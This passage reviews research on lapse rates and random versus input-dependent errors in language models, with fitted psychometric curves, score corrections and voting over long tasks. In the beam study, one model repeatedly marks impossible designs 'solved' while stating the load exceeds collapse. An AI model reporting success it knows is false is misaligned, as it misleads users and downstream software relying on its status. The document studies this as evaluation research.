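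Other changes of wording make little difference. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 20 factual questions, each in a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant addition, such as a threat or the offer of a tip, and drew 20 responses to each version. For every standard model from OpenAI and Anthropic, all 60 responses to a question were compatible with one another on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and for half of these models they were compatible on all 20. Some models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave contradicted themselves far more often, but mostly between responses to the same version. An evaluator who uses this test should therefore change the numbers and details of a question as well as its tone.

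### Errors as accumulated noise

Failures that depend on the input can still look random. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose such an explanation for errors on long, repetitive tasks like adding two long numbers. At each step of such a task, a language model needs only a few of the earlier tokens. They argue that the model also gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, which causes small errors that build up, and that it writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold τ.

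They describe the largest error during a task as a vector with q components. Each component comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task. The variance grows with the square of c because the same few tokens keep recurring, so their errors tend to add up and not cancel out. The model succeeds if the squared length of the vector stays below τ². Writing r for qσ²/τ², the probability of success is

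a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

In this formula, γ is the incomplete gamma function, not the guess rate, and Γ is the complete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula's predictions for r = 0.0001 with those of a simpler assumption, that every step has an independent 0.46% risk of error, which makes the two predictions equal at a length of 100.

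| Length of task | Success with accumulated noise | Success with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with about 200,000 different prompts. The independent-error formula fitted the results poorly, while the accumulated-noise formula fitted well in most cases. The accumulated-noise formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit when the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. The researchers suspect that without such a prompt, the model switches methods depending on how long the numbers are.

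According to this theory, models should almost never fail short tasks, so accumulated noise cannot explain failures on very easy items. Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed short lists less accurately than the formula predicts, so there may be an additional cause. A lapse rate would produce this shortfall on short lists, but the formula does not include one, and Raju and Netrapalli did not test whether adding it would improve the fit.

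Under the theory, the error also depends on the input and not on temperature, so a given sum should fail every time or never. The experiments did not test this, because they measured accuracy across different prompts. All three models reasoned before answering, and random sampling could change that reasoning between runs. Running the same few hundred prompts ten times each would show whether the same sums always fail. Some evidence already suggests that errors depend on how the task is presented. Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately when prompted to turn numbers into polynomials, which label each digit with its place value, than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

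Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed directly, in *Physics of Language Models*, that some errors do not come from sampling. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems and could predict some mistakes from a model's internal state before the model had written any of its answer.

### The random part

The main experiment by Graham and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how often recent models lapse. They wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and drew 20 responses per question from each of 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the 16, sorted the responses into groups that contradicted one another. All 20 responses were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

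If a lapse always produces a response that contradicts the others, the probability that all 20 responses to a question are compatible is (1 − ℓ)²⁰, where ℓ is the lapse probability. The reported range then corresponds to ℓ between 0.3% and 1.7%. The true values are probably lower, because some contradictions must come from questions that a model answers inconsistently even without lapses. But an off-task response that contradicts none of the others could have been missed, and 20 compatible responses can all be wrong.

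Graham and colleagues also define a "lapse rate" as how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On hard questions from GPQA and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, this rate was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families. Their definition is much broader than λ because it includes errors on questions near the limit of a model's ability, such as those it fails 40% of the time.

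The most detailed study of random error has a similar difficulty. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually drew at least 30 samples per question and split the error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. They call the random share of the error "error-incoherence". Graham and colleagues show that when a model's most common answer to a question is right, nearly all its errors on that question count as random. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore has an error-incoherence of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of 0.125.

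A high error-incoherence value does not show that the errors are lapses. In the 200-item example, the value would be 1 if every error were a lapse and 0 if the errors all came from six items that always produce the same wrong answer. It would still be roughly 0.85 if the failure rate varied from item to item, even though a failed item would then be about ten times as likely as the average item to fail on the next attempt.

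Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Even among responses to the same question, the longer ones varied more than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that agents' runs diverge as they go on, but it doesn't fit a constant lapse rate.

On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as models in the Qwen3 family got larger, so the errors that remained were more consistent. Mistakes in the answer key could explain the fall, since a larger model that has mastered the easy questions will still be marked wrong on every mislabelled one. Repeatedly sampling answers to relabelled questions, such as those in the platinum benchmarks, would show how much of the remaining error comes from the models. The flaw that Graham and colleagues identified cannot explain the fall, because it makes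 the measure rise as models improve.

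## Lapse rates fitted to language models

Repeated sampling shows whether errors recur on particular questions, but it does not give a lapse rate in the psychophysical sense. To estimate one, an evaluator has to place items at known distances from a limit and fit a curve. Yang and Wang (2026) did this with 12 models in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. Several of their fitted lapse rates exceed 40%, but most of the failures that produced those rates were not lapses.

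### Beams and disks at known distances from a limit

Yang and Wang asked engineering questions about steel beams and spinning disks. A beam collapses above a certain load, and a disk bursts above a certain speed. Two independent programs calculated each limit, and the researchers then set the stated load or speed a chosen distance above or below it. If c is the limit and d the stated value, the distance is the margin

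m = d/c − 1

A beam with a margin of 0.3 must carry 30% more than the load that makes it collapse, so the design is impossible. A negative margin means the design is possible.

Each beam question asked for four quantities. When the stated load is too high, three of them still have correct values. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading, has no correct value because the beam could never have carried the load. The model marked its whole reply as either "solved" or "cannot solve". Answering "cannot solve" counts as rejecting the design, which is right for an impossible design and a false alarm for a possible one. The main test had 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, and 18 impossible and 18 possible disks. The instructions did not warn that some designs were impossible. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 4,860 calls.

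The fitted curve for impossible designs is

P(reject) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ[(log₁₀ m − log₁₀ μ)/s]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at the margin μ and a width s measured in factors of ten. This is the psychometric function with the margin as stimulus strength and a rejection as the "yes" response. The function's lower asymptote γ is the false-alarm rate, so it also has to fit the results for possible designs. The lapse rate λ is the share of impossible designs that the model would fail to reject no matter how far beyond the limit they were.

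GPT-6-Luna's results show why the curve needs γ. The model rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 possible ones. Its fitted γ is 0.75, so its rejections are weak evidence that it recognised an impossible design.

Yang and Wang also asked each model for the limits alone, to measure how precisely it could calculate them. Opus 5's median error was 0.013% for beams and 0.002% for disks. Poor calculation therefore cannot explain why Opus 5 would accept a beam loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse.

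### Large estimates and wide intervals

The table gives a selection of the fitted lapse rates. A possible design counts as solved only if every requested answer is correct.

| Model and designs | Impossible designs rejected | Fitted λ | 95% interval | Possible designs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | 2 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| Opus 5, beams | 1 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
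| Gemini 4 Argon, beams | 3 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.24 to 0.88 | 16 of 20 |
| Opus 5, disks | 9 of 18 | 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.65 | 18 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8, disks | 5 of 18 | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 17 of 18 |
| Fable 5.1, beams | 43 of 66 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 66 of 66 |

Two of the intervals cover every possible value because λ is hard to estimate when performance never gets near its upper limit. Opus 5's estimate of 0.75 comes from a single rejection among the four beams at the largest margin, 30%. A curve with a λ of 0, a midpoint of 35% and a width of 0.1 fits its beam results equally well. The two curves differ only at margins that Yang and Wang did not test. At a margin of 100%, the curve with a λ of 0.75 predicts that Opus 5 would reject a quarter of impossible beams, while the curve with a λ of 0 predicts that it would reject practically all of them.

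The bounds on the fit also affect the estimate. Yang and Wang capped the midpoint at 30% but let λ go as high as 1 − γ. Researchers who test people often cap λ tightly instead. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of human vision, followed Wichmann and Hill in capping λ at 0.06. With that cap and no limit on the midpoint, Opus 5's failures would have produced a high threshold estimate.

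Small changes in the data can also change the fitted λ a lot. Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in the main test and 10 of 18 when it could run Python code. The fitted λ was 0.41 in the main test and 0.00 with Python.

Fable 5.1 has a much narrower interval because it attempted more beams and rejected most of those with large margins. But Yang and Wang gave it three sets of beams from the same generator, and the fitted 0.17 is an average over sets with quite different failure rates. Above the margin at which it began rejecting most designs, it missed 3 of 8 impossible beams in one set, 5 of 20 in another and 1 of 24 in the third. Chance alone would produce differences this large only about 3% of the time.

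Yang and Wang treat the fits as descriptions and base their conclusions on the counts. The three best models made almost no errors to fit. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received, GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, and none of the three raised a false alarm.

### Why Opus 5's failures were not lapses

The possible designs provide the simplest test of whether the failures were lapses. A lapse is equally likely on every item, and a reply that ignored the question could not contain four correct engineering results. Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams, which would have had a probability of less than one in a trillion if it had lapsed on 75% of beams. The cause of its failures on the impossible beams therefore did not affect the possible ones.

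Opus 5's replies were also about the design it was given. It accepted 19 impossible beams. In seven of those replies, it wrote that the load was beyond collapse and still reported "solved". In another, it gave a collapse load below the stated load without comparing the two. Ten more replies depended on an ambiguity in the question. The beam has two sections that meet at a middle support, and in standard theory the beam's strength there is that of the weaker section. This rule was not in the question, and using the stronger section makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible.

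Those 14 beams are weak evidence of any failure, but the other six are impossible on either reading. Opus 5 accepted five of the six, each time stating that the load was too high. Yang and Wang later reran all 20 beams with the rule spelled out. Opus 5 rejected five and accepted 15, and it still stated the violation for 13 of those it accepted. A text-matching filter sorted the replies, and no person checked the results. A second model, which did not see the filter's labels, agreed with them on 83 of 94 replies.

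Opus 5's median output was about 52,000 tokens on the impossible designs it accepted and 29,000 on those it rejected, so it did not fail by cutting its work short either.

The most direct test used 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. Yang and Wang stated the rule about the weaker section and declared all the data exact. When Opus 5 had to give full answers with a single status, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. When they asked it only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and none of the possible designs. If it had lapsed at a rate of 21 in 40 and guessed "yes" or "no" at random on each lapse, it would have had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of rejecting all 40. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected every impossible beam when asked only about feasibility, including the six it had accepted in full answers.

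The feasibility question is a separate, simpler task, so it cannot show what either model had worked out while writing a full answer, but it does show that the fitted λ is not a limit on their ability to recognise impossible designs. The failures still matter for software that acts on the reported status, because it would pass on a result for a beam that cannot exist.

The wording of the instructions also changed the failure rate. The original instructions told the model to answer "cannot solve" if it could not give a valid answer. With this wording, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 original impossible beams in one set of runs. It rejected 10 when told to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each quantity had its own status. The separate statuses did not consistently help on new designs.

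It is still unknown why Opus 5 accepts an impossible beam. It may do so to avoid withdrawing the three valid answers, in which case it should reject fewer beams when a question asks for more valid answers. On new beams, rejections instead rose from 14 of 20 when the question asked for no other answers to 18 of 20 when it asked for three.

### Failures that look random

Opus 5's results on impossible disks look much more like lapses. It rejected 5 of 10 disks at margins of 1% or less and 4 of 8 at margins of 3% or 6%, so the size of the violation made no visible difference. In a second run, it missed 6 of the 9 disks it had missed before and 4 of the 9 it had rejected before. With so few disks, this is consistent with an independent 50% chance of failure each time.

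Opus 5 solved all 18 possible disks but failed on half the impossible ones, so an evaluator who had tested only impossible disks could easily have concluded that it lapsed on half its attempts. Yang and Wang then changed the instructions, telling the models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. With these instructions, Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disks, and so did Opus 4.8, which had rejected only five before. Neither model rejected a possible disk. Zhang predicts that higher stakes lower the fitted lapse rate, but the new instructions also reminded the models that they could decline, so the stakes may not explain the whole change.

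Repeating only the impossible disks would not have shown that the failures depended on the kind of question, so a test for lapses also needs other kinds of items that are equally easy for the model.

The most likely lapse in the data is GPT-6.1-Sol's calculation of the collapse load of one beam, which was wrong by 33%. Its other 19 limit calculations were accurate enough to pass. Yang and Wang do not report asking it about that beam again, so this could instead be an error it makes every time.

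### Calls that returned no answer

Gemini 4 Argon's fitted λ of 0.63 has a different cause. The model returned no answer in 19 of its 76 calls. Fourteen of these reached the 45-minute time limit, and five ended after repeated errors from the software running the model. These failures might look like lapses, since they involve no visible mistake by the model.

If the 19 silent calls had been equally likely on every design, about five would have fallen on the 20 impossible beams, five on the 20 possible beams and nine on the 36 disks. Instead, 15 fell on impossible beams, 4 on possible beams and none on disks. The chance of all 19 missing the disks would be about one in three million. Beams may take longer, which might explain why they had more silent calls than disks, but not why the two kinds of beam differed, since both came from the same generator and had the same questions. If the 19 calls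 had fallen on beams at random, 15 or more would have been on impossible ones only about once in 1,600 times.

Even the error messages depended on whether the design was possible. Across all the experiments, the software that ran the two Gemini models reported an error in 66 attempts at impossible designs and one attempt at a possible design. An evaluator reading only the log might have blamed the serving system and treated the errors as noise. Failed sign-ins and sudden exits interrupted 71 attempts at impossible designs and 74 at possible ones, as expected if these faults were unrelated to the question. Yang and Wang repeated the interrupted attempts, so the interruptions did not affect the scores.

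The main analysis counts a call without an answer as a failure to reject an impossible design. The next table shows how much this choice affects the results for the 20 impossible beams.

| Model | Rejected | Accepted | No answer | Rejected, share of all calls | Rejected, share of answered calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 2 | 15 | 15% | 60% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 35% | 70% |
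| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 13 | 5 | 10% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

As a share of all calls, Gemini 4 Argon performs about as badly as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5. But it wrongly reported "solved" for only two beams, both 0.3% beyond collapse, while Opus 5 did so for 19. At margins of 3% or more, Gemini 4 Argon gave an answer for three beams and rejected all of them. Excluding calls that returned no answer, its estimated λ would be zero, but three answers are too few to rule out a λ as high as 60%.

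Leaving out calls that returned no answer also biases the result, because the remaining beams are the ones the model could finish in time. Which percentage to use depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a usable answer should count a missing answer as a failure, but someone worried about false "solved" reports should count only the accepted designs. An evaluator can serve both by reporting rejections, acceptances and missing answers separately.

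### Curves without a lapse rate

Other researchers leave the lapse parameter out of the psychometric curves they fit to models. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed noise patterns to models that accept images and asked whether a pattern was visible. They varied the pattern's contrast and fineness, worded the question in 25 ways and used 10 images per condition. They fitted the same Weibull function as Wichmann and Hill to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast, but without γ or λ. The curve therefore runs from 0% to 100%, as if a model never reported a pattern in a blank image and never missed a strong one. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, which here is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%.

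If a model breaks either assumption, the 50% point moves even though the model's vision is unchanged. The table shows how far it moves for a curve with β = 3, the steepness in Wichmann and Hill's simulations.

| "Yes" to a blank image (γ) | Strong patterns missed (λ) | Shift in the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% higher |
| 0% | 30% | 22% higher |
| 20% | 0% | 12% lower |
| 10% | 10% | none |

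If a model missed more than half of all strong patterns, its detection rate would never reach 50%, but a curve fitted to rise to 100% would still give a threshold. Forcing the curve to 100% can also distort its slope, as it does for human observers.

Leaving out γ and λ matters particularly here because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the estimated sensitivity of some models depended strongly on the wording of the question. A new wording might change how well a model detects the pattern, or only how readily it answers "yes". Without γ and λ in the curve, either change appears as a change in contrast sensitivity. The experiment included blank images and contrasts up to 0.8, so for patterns with low thresholds the data could have supported estimates of both the lower and upper limits of the curve. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026)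 included such limits for its human observers, who judged whether an image showed a duck or a rabbit. It used one λ for both ends of the curve.

Omitting the lapse rate probably did less harm in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted logistic curves to the choices of models that compared, for instance, the contrast of two noise patches. The models they ran locally always gave the same output for the same image, so whether those models erred depended only on the image. The researchers also recorded how strongly a model favoured its chosen answer over the alternative, which gives a check on lapses independent of the fitted curve.

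In most cases, a model favoured its wrong answers less strongly as the stimulus got stronger. Sensory noise would produce this pattern, because only an unusually misleading image can cause an error on an easy comparison, and even then the model would favour the wrong answer only slightly. Errors unrelated to the stimulus would not show this decline. Gemma 3 12B's errors on the contrast task showed no decline, but Kumaran and colleagues regard that result as neutral.

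They also let Qwen 2.5 7B withdraw its answers on the contrast task. Its accuracy was 92.2% over all trials and 99.95% on the 12% of trials where it kept its answer. Errors unrelated to its confidence would be as common on those trials as on all trials, so they occurred on at most about 0.05% of trials.

The same study's memory task is harder to interpret. Qwen had to say which of two cities had more people and was right only 61.8% of the time, and its accuracy rose slowly as the population difference grew. Fitting a curve without λ attributes this to a shallow slope. Some of the errors might instead come from cities the model knows almost nothing about, where even a large population difference would not help. Those errors would lower the upper limit of the curve, but they would not be lapses because they would depend on the cities.

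## How lapses change benchmark scores and rankings

Most benchmarks report one number for each model, the percentage of items it got right. Lapses lower that number, and they can also change which model ranks first if some models lapse more often than others.

### The score formula

Suppose a model would answer a share A of a benchmark's items correctly if it never lapsed. A is its competence on those items. If it lapses on a share ℓ of its attempts, whatever the item, and a lapsed response counts as correct with probability k, its expected score is

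S = (1 − ℓ)A + ℓk

Solving for A gives the correction

A = (S − ℓk) / (1 − ℓ)

With k = 1 this is Abbott's formula from insecticide testing, where lapses take the place of insects that would have died anyway.

Lapses can make a more competent model rank below a less competent one. On a test where a lapsed response never counts as correct, a model with a competence of 96% that lapses on 3% of its attempts scores 0.97 × 96%, or 93.1%. A second model with a competence of 94% that never lapses scores 94% and ranks higher. Lapses cause over 40% of the first model's errors. On a test with four options, where a lapse produces a random letter, the first model would score 93.9% and still rank second.

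Lapses lower a model's expected score by ℓ(A − k), where ℓ is the lapse probability, A is the model's competence (its score without lapses) and k is its expected score on a lapsed item. Strong models therefore lose more than weak ones at the same lapse probability. If ℓ is 3% and k is 0, a model with 96% competence loses 2.9 points and one with 30% competence loses 0.9. A model with competence A₁ scores below a weaker model that has competence A₂ and never lapses once ℓ exceeds (A₁ − A₂)/(A₁ − k). With k at 0, a model with 96% competence falls behind one with 94% once its lapse probability exceeds about 2.1%. If two models lapse equally often, their order stays the same and the gap between them shrinks slightly.

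The correction is only as precise as the estimate of ℓ. An evaluator who measures a lapse probability of 3% from 200 attempts at catch items has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and almost all of that error carries over to the corrected score. This standard error is more than half of the two-point gap between the models, and reducing it to half a point would take about 1,160 attempts. An overestimate of ℓ can also give an impossible result, since assuming a lapse probability of 7% would put the first model's competence above 100%.

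### From a corrected score to competence

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) points out that inferring competence from a score requires a theory of how errors arise. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. If the true score means competence, A, lapses violate both assumptions, because the error they cause averages −ℓ(A − k) and grows with competence. Repeating the test therefore gives an increasingly precise estimate of S, not of A.

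An evaluator cannot separate competence from lapses using the score alone. If the model never answers correctly during a lapse (k = 0), a score of 93.1% fits a competence of 93.1% with no lapses, a competence of 100% with a lapse probability ℓ of 6.9%, and combinations in between. To choose among these, the evaluator has to know k and show that lapses exist, that they are equally likely on every item, and that ℓ was the same on the benchmark as when it was measured.

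The objection to the claim that lapses exist is that most failures researchers have examined recur on particular items, and that lapses seem to affect less than 2% of responses to short questions. If none of the first model's failures were lapses, its competence would be 93.1%, and the correction would have overstated it by three points.

The assumption that lapses are equally likely is harder to defend. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, sorted into three tiers (A-go, B-divert and C-stop), and gives most agents three attempts at each task. In the B-divert tier, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts. How much results varied between attempts depended on both the agent and the tier. GLM-5.3-Flash's results varied less on A-go tasks than on C-stop tasks, while the reverse was true for Claude Sonnet 5.

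The correction is biased when lapse probability differs between items. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. The model has a competence of 100% and a lapse probability of 1% on the easy items, and 60% and 5% on the hard ones. Its overall competence is 80%, but it scores 78%. Correcting the score with the 1% measured on easy items gives 78.8%, which is too low. Even correcting with the true average of 3% gives 80.4%, slightly too high, because most lapses fall on items the model would often have failed anyway.

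It is hard to know k if some of a model's lapses produce unreadable replies and others produce random letters. If k were 0.25 but the evaluator assumed it was 0, they would correct a score of 93.1% to 96.0%, although the model's true competence was 95.2%.

Lapse probabilities can also change with test conditions, as the rate of infrastructure errors did in Anthropic's experiment with resource limits. If an evaluator measured the 3% during a temporary server fault, and the model lapsed on only 1% of its benchmark attempts, its competence would be 94.1%, almost the same as its rival's.

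Even a perfect correction for lapses gives only a model's success rate on the benchmark's items as worded. Jo and Wilson compared seven small open models' scores on eight tasks with their average scores on reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points in either direction. A three-point correction for lapses is small compared with the largest of these differences. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark. Establishing that ability takes several benchmarks and a model of how their scores relate to it.

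### When the uncorrected score is the right one

A stronger objection to correcting for lapses is that users encounter them too. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent should solve a task without the user asking again, which makes single-attempt success a central measure. On this view, the model that scores 94% is the better product, and the correction would mislead buyers.

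The objection applies only to lapses that users would encounter. Suppose timeouts in the test software cause two of the first model's three percentage points of lapses, and the product has no such time limit. Users would then see a success rate of 0.99 × 96%, or 95.0%, above the rival's 94%. A score for buyers should exclude the timeouts and count the other lapses.

A score fully corrected for lapses is useful to someone who can remove their cause or try again. A developer about to repair a serving fault wants to know how the model will do afterwards. A company whose software can check each answer may ask again after a failure. The corrected score is also useful in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user can retry too.

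### Combining repeated attempts

Averaging several attempts at each item makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu consider M tasks drawn at random from a larger population, with N attempts at each. If r is a task's success probability and τ² is the variance of r between tasks, the variance of the average score is

[τ² + E(r(1 − r))/N] / M

where E is the average over tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5, which is far too small.

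An evaluator can also combine the attempts by a rule other than averaging. The table shows how three rules treat four kinds of item.

| Item | One attempt | At least three of five correct | At least one of five correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do it but lapses on 3% of attempts | 97% | 99.97% | nearly 100% | 86% |
| Model succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 99.8% | 17% |
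| Model guesses blindly among four options | 25% | 10% | 76% | 0.1% |
| Model is always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting removes almost all the effect of lapses without rewarding guesses. It also raises the score on items the model usually gets right and lowers it on items the model usually gets wrong, so the result reflects both the model and the voting. Voting requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or letters. It is harder to use on code, because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common.

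Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds removes lapses too. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses success over many attempts to decide whether a task lies within a model's "capability set". This is reasonable for a task like writing a complex program, where one success is good evidence of ability. It fails when a model can succeed by luck. With 20 attempts, a blind guesser has a 99.7% chance of getting a four-option question right at least once.

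Counting a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds can understate what a model can do, and Bjarnason and colleagues call this measure a pessimistic bound. A model that can do every task but lapses on 3% of attempts would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 54% of tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each from the same starting state. An attempt passed only if it left the right records in the database. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on all 20 attempts.

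These figures also limit how much lapses can matter. If a lapsed attempt always fails, no task's success probability r can exceed 1 − ℓ, so r²⁰ is at most r(1 − ℓ)¹⁹. Averaging over tasks gives

ℓ ≤ 1 − (share solved on all 20 attempts / share of single attempts passed)^(1/19)

The next table applies this to three models, ignoring sampling error.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks solved all 20 times | Highest possible ℓ | Highest corrected score |
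|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 1.8% | 67.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Claude Opus 5 failed a third of its attempts, but lapses that were equally likely on every task could explain little more than one percentage point of that. Correcting for such lapses could not change the order of the three models either, because each model's highest corrected score is below the uncorrected score of the model above it. The true lapse probabilities may be much lower than the maximums used here, because other causes of inconsistency also reduce the number of tasks an agent solves all 20 times.

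The choice of scoring rule can matter more than any correction for lapses. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks of this kind, which raised its success rate on single attempts from 51.7% to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference between the two versions in the share of tasks solved at least once in 5 or in 20 attempts. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. A lower lapse probability would also make the model more consistent, but it would have helped on every solvable task. The success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although chance probably explains many of the falls.

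### Errors over many steps

A lapse probability that hardly changes scores on a benchmark of short questions can make a model almost certain to fail a long task. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model that completes n steps half the time must have an error probability of about 0.69/n per step. For a million steps, that is less than one error in a million. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly over long sequences even when every step is simple, and concludes that models need to work through such tasks in separate pieces.

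Errors within a single long run are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that do not reason before answering make more mistakes when their earlier output contains mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason first did not show this effect.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voting can stop errors from compounding. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and showed it only the general strategy, the last move and the current position, so earlier mistakes could not mislead it.

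For each move, the system drew answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a wrong answer has probability q and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with a required lead of D votes with probability

1 / (1 + [q/(1 − q)]^D)

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power 1,048,575.

| Required lead in votes | Puzzle solved, 0.1% error per answer | Puzzle solved, 1% error per answer |
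|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need few extra votes per step. Voting on whole solutions would not work, because a model with a 0.1% error rate per move would practically never write an error-free solution.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. This is good evidence that most of the model's errors were random, because voting cannot correct an error the model makes most of the time. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move failed in both runs. At an error rate of around one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and all of them would have recurred if they had come from moves the model always gets wrong.

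But some errors did not behave like lapses. During the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected by chance. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system replaced answers that were too long or badly formatted, which removed some of the repeated errors. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on even one move, more votes would have made failure more likely.

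The task was also unusually well suited to voting, because every step was small, had one right answer and followed a strategy that the researchers supplied. Few real tasks divide into steps like these, and another vote cannot always fix an action already taken, such as sending a customer the wrong refund.

### An upper limit for each item

Educational testers have a model with a parameter that looks like a lapse rate. Item response theory estimates test takers' ability and items' difficulty together. In its four-parameter version, the probability that a test taker of ability θ answers an item correctly is

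P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The lower limit c allows for guessing, and the upper limit d allows for failures by even the most able test takers. In the psychometric function, c is γ and d is 1 − λ.

*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) introduced the upper asymptote, d, and tested it on four sets of student data. It improved the fit in only two of them, and estimates of ability hardly changed. But a single careless error can matter on a short test. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ten-item test on which one person gets the five easiest items right, and another misses the easiest item but gets the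 next four right.

| Model | Ability, five easiest right | Ability, easiest item missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters (c = 0, d = 1) | 0.06 | −0.76 | 0.82 |
| Three parameters (c = 0.2, d = 1) | −0.22 | −1.64 | 1.42 |
| Four parameters (c = 0.2, d = 0.95) | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.06 |

The problem gets worse if the model allows for guesses but not for careless errors, because it then counts some of the correct answers as luck and gives the one error more weight.

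If d is set for each item, it is the same for every test taker, so it cannot show that one model lapses more than another. Showing that requires a separate ℓ for each model. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) gives each item its own d and attributes it to lapses such as inattention. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* likewise calls it "item-specific" carelessness. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* instead describes an upper limit that varies between individuals, although the formula it prints has a single d for everyone.

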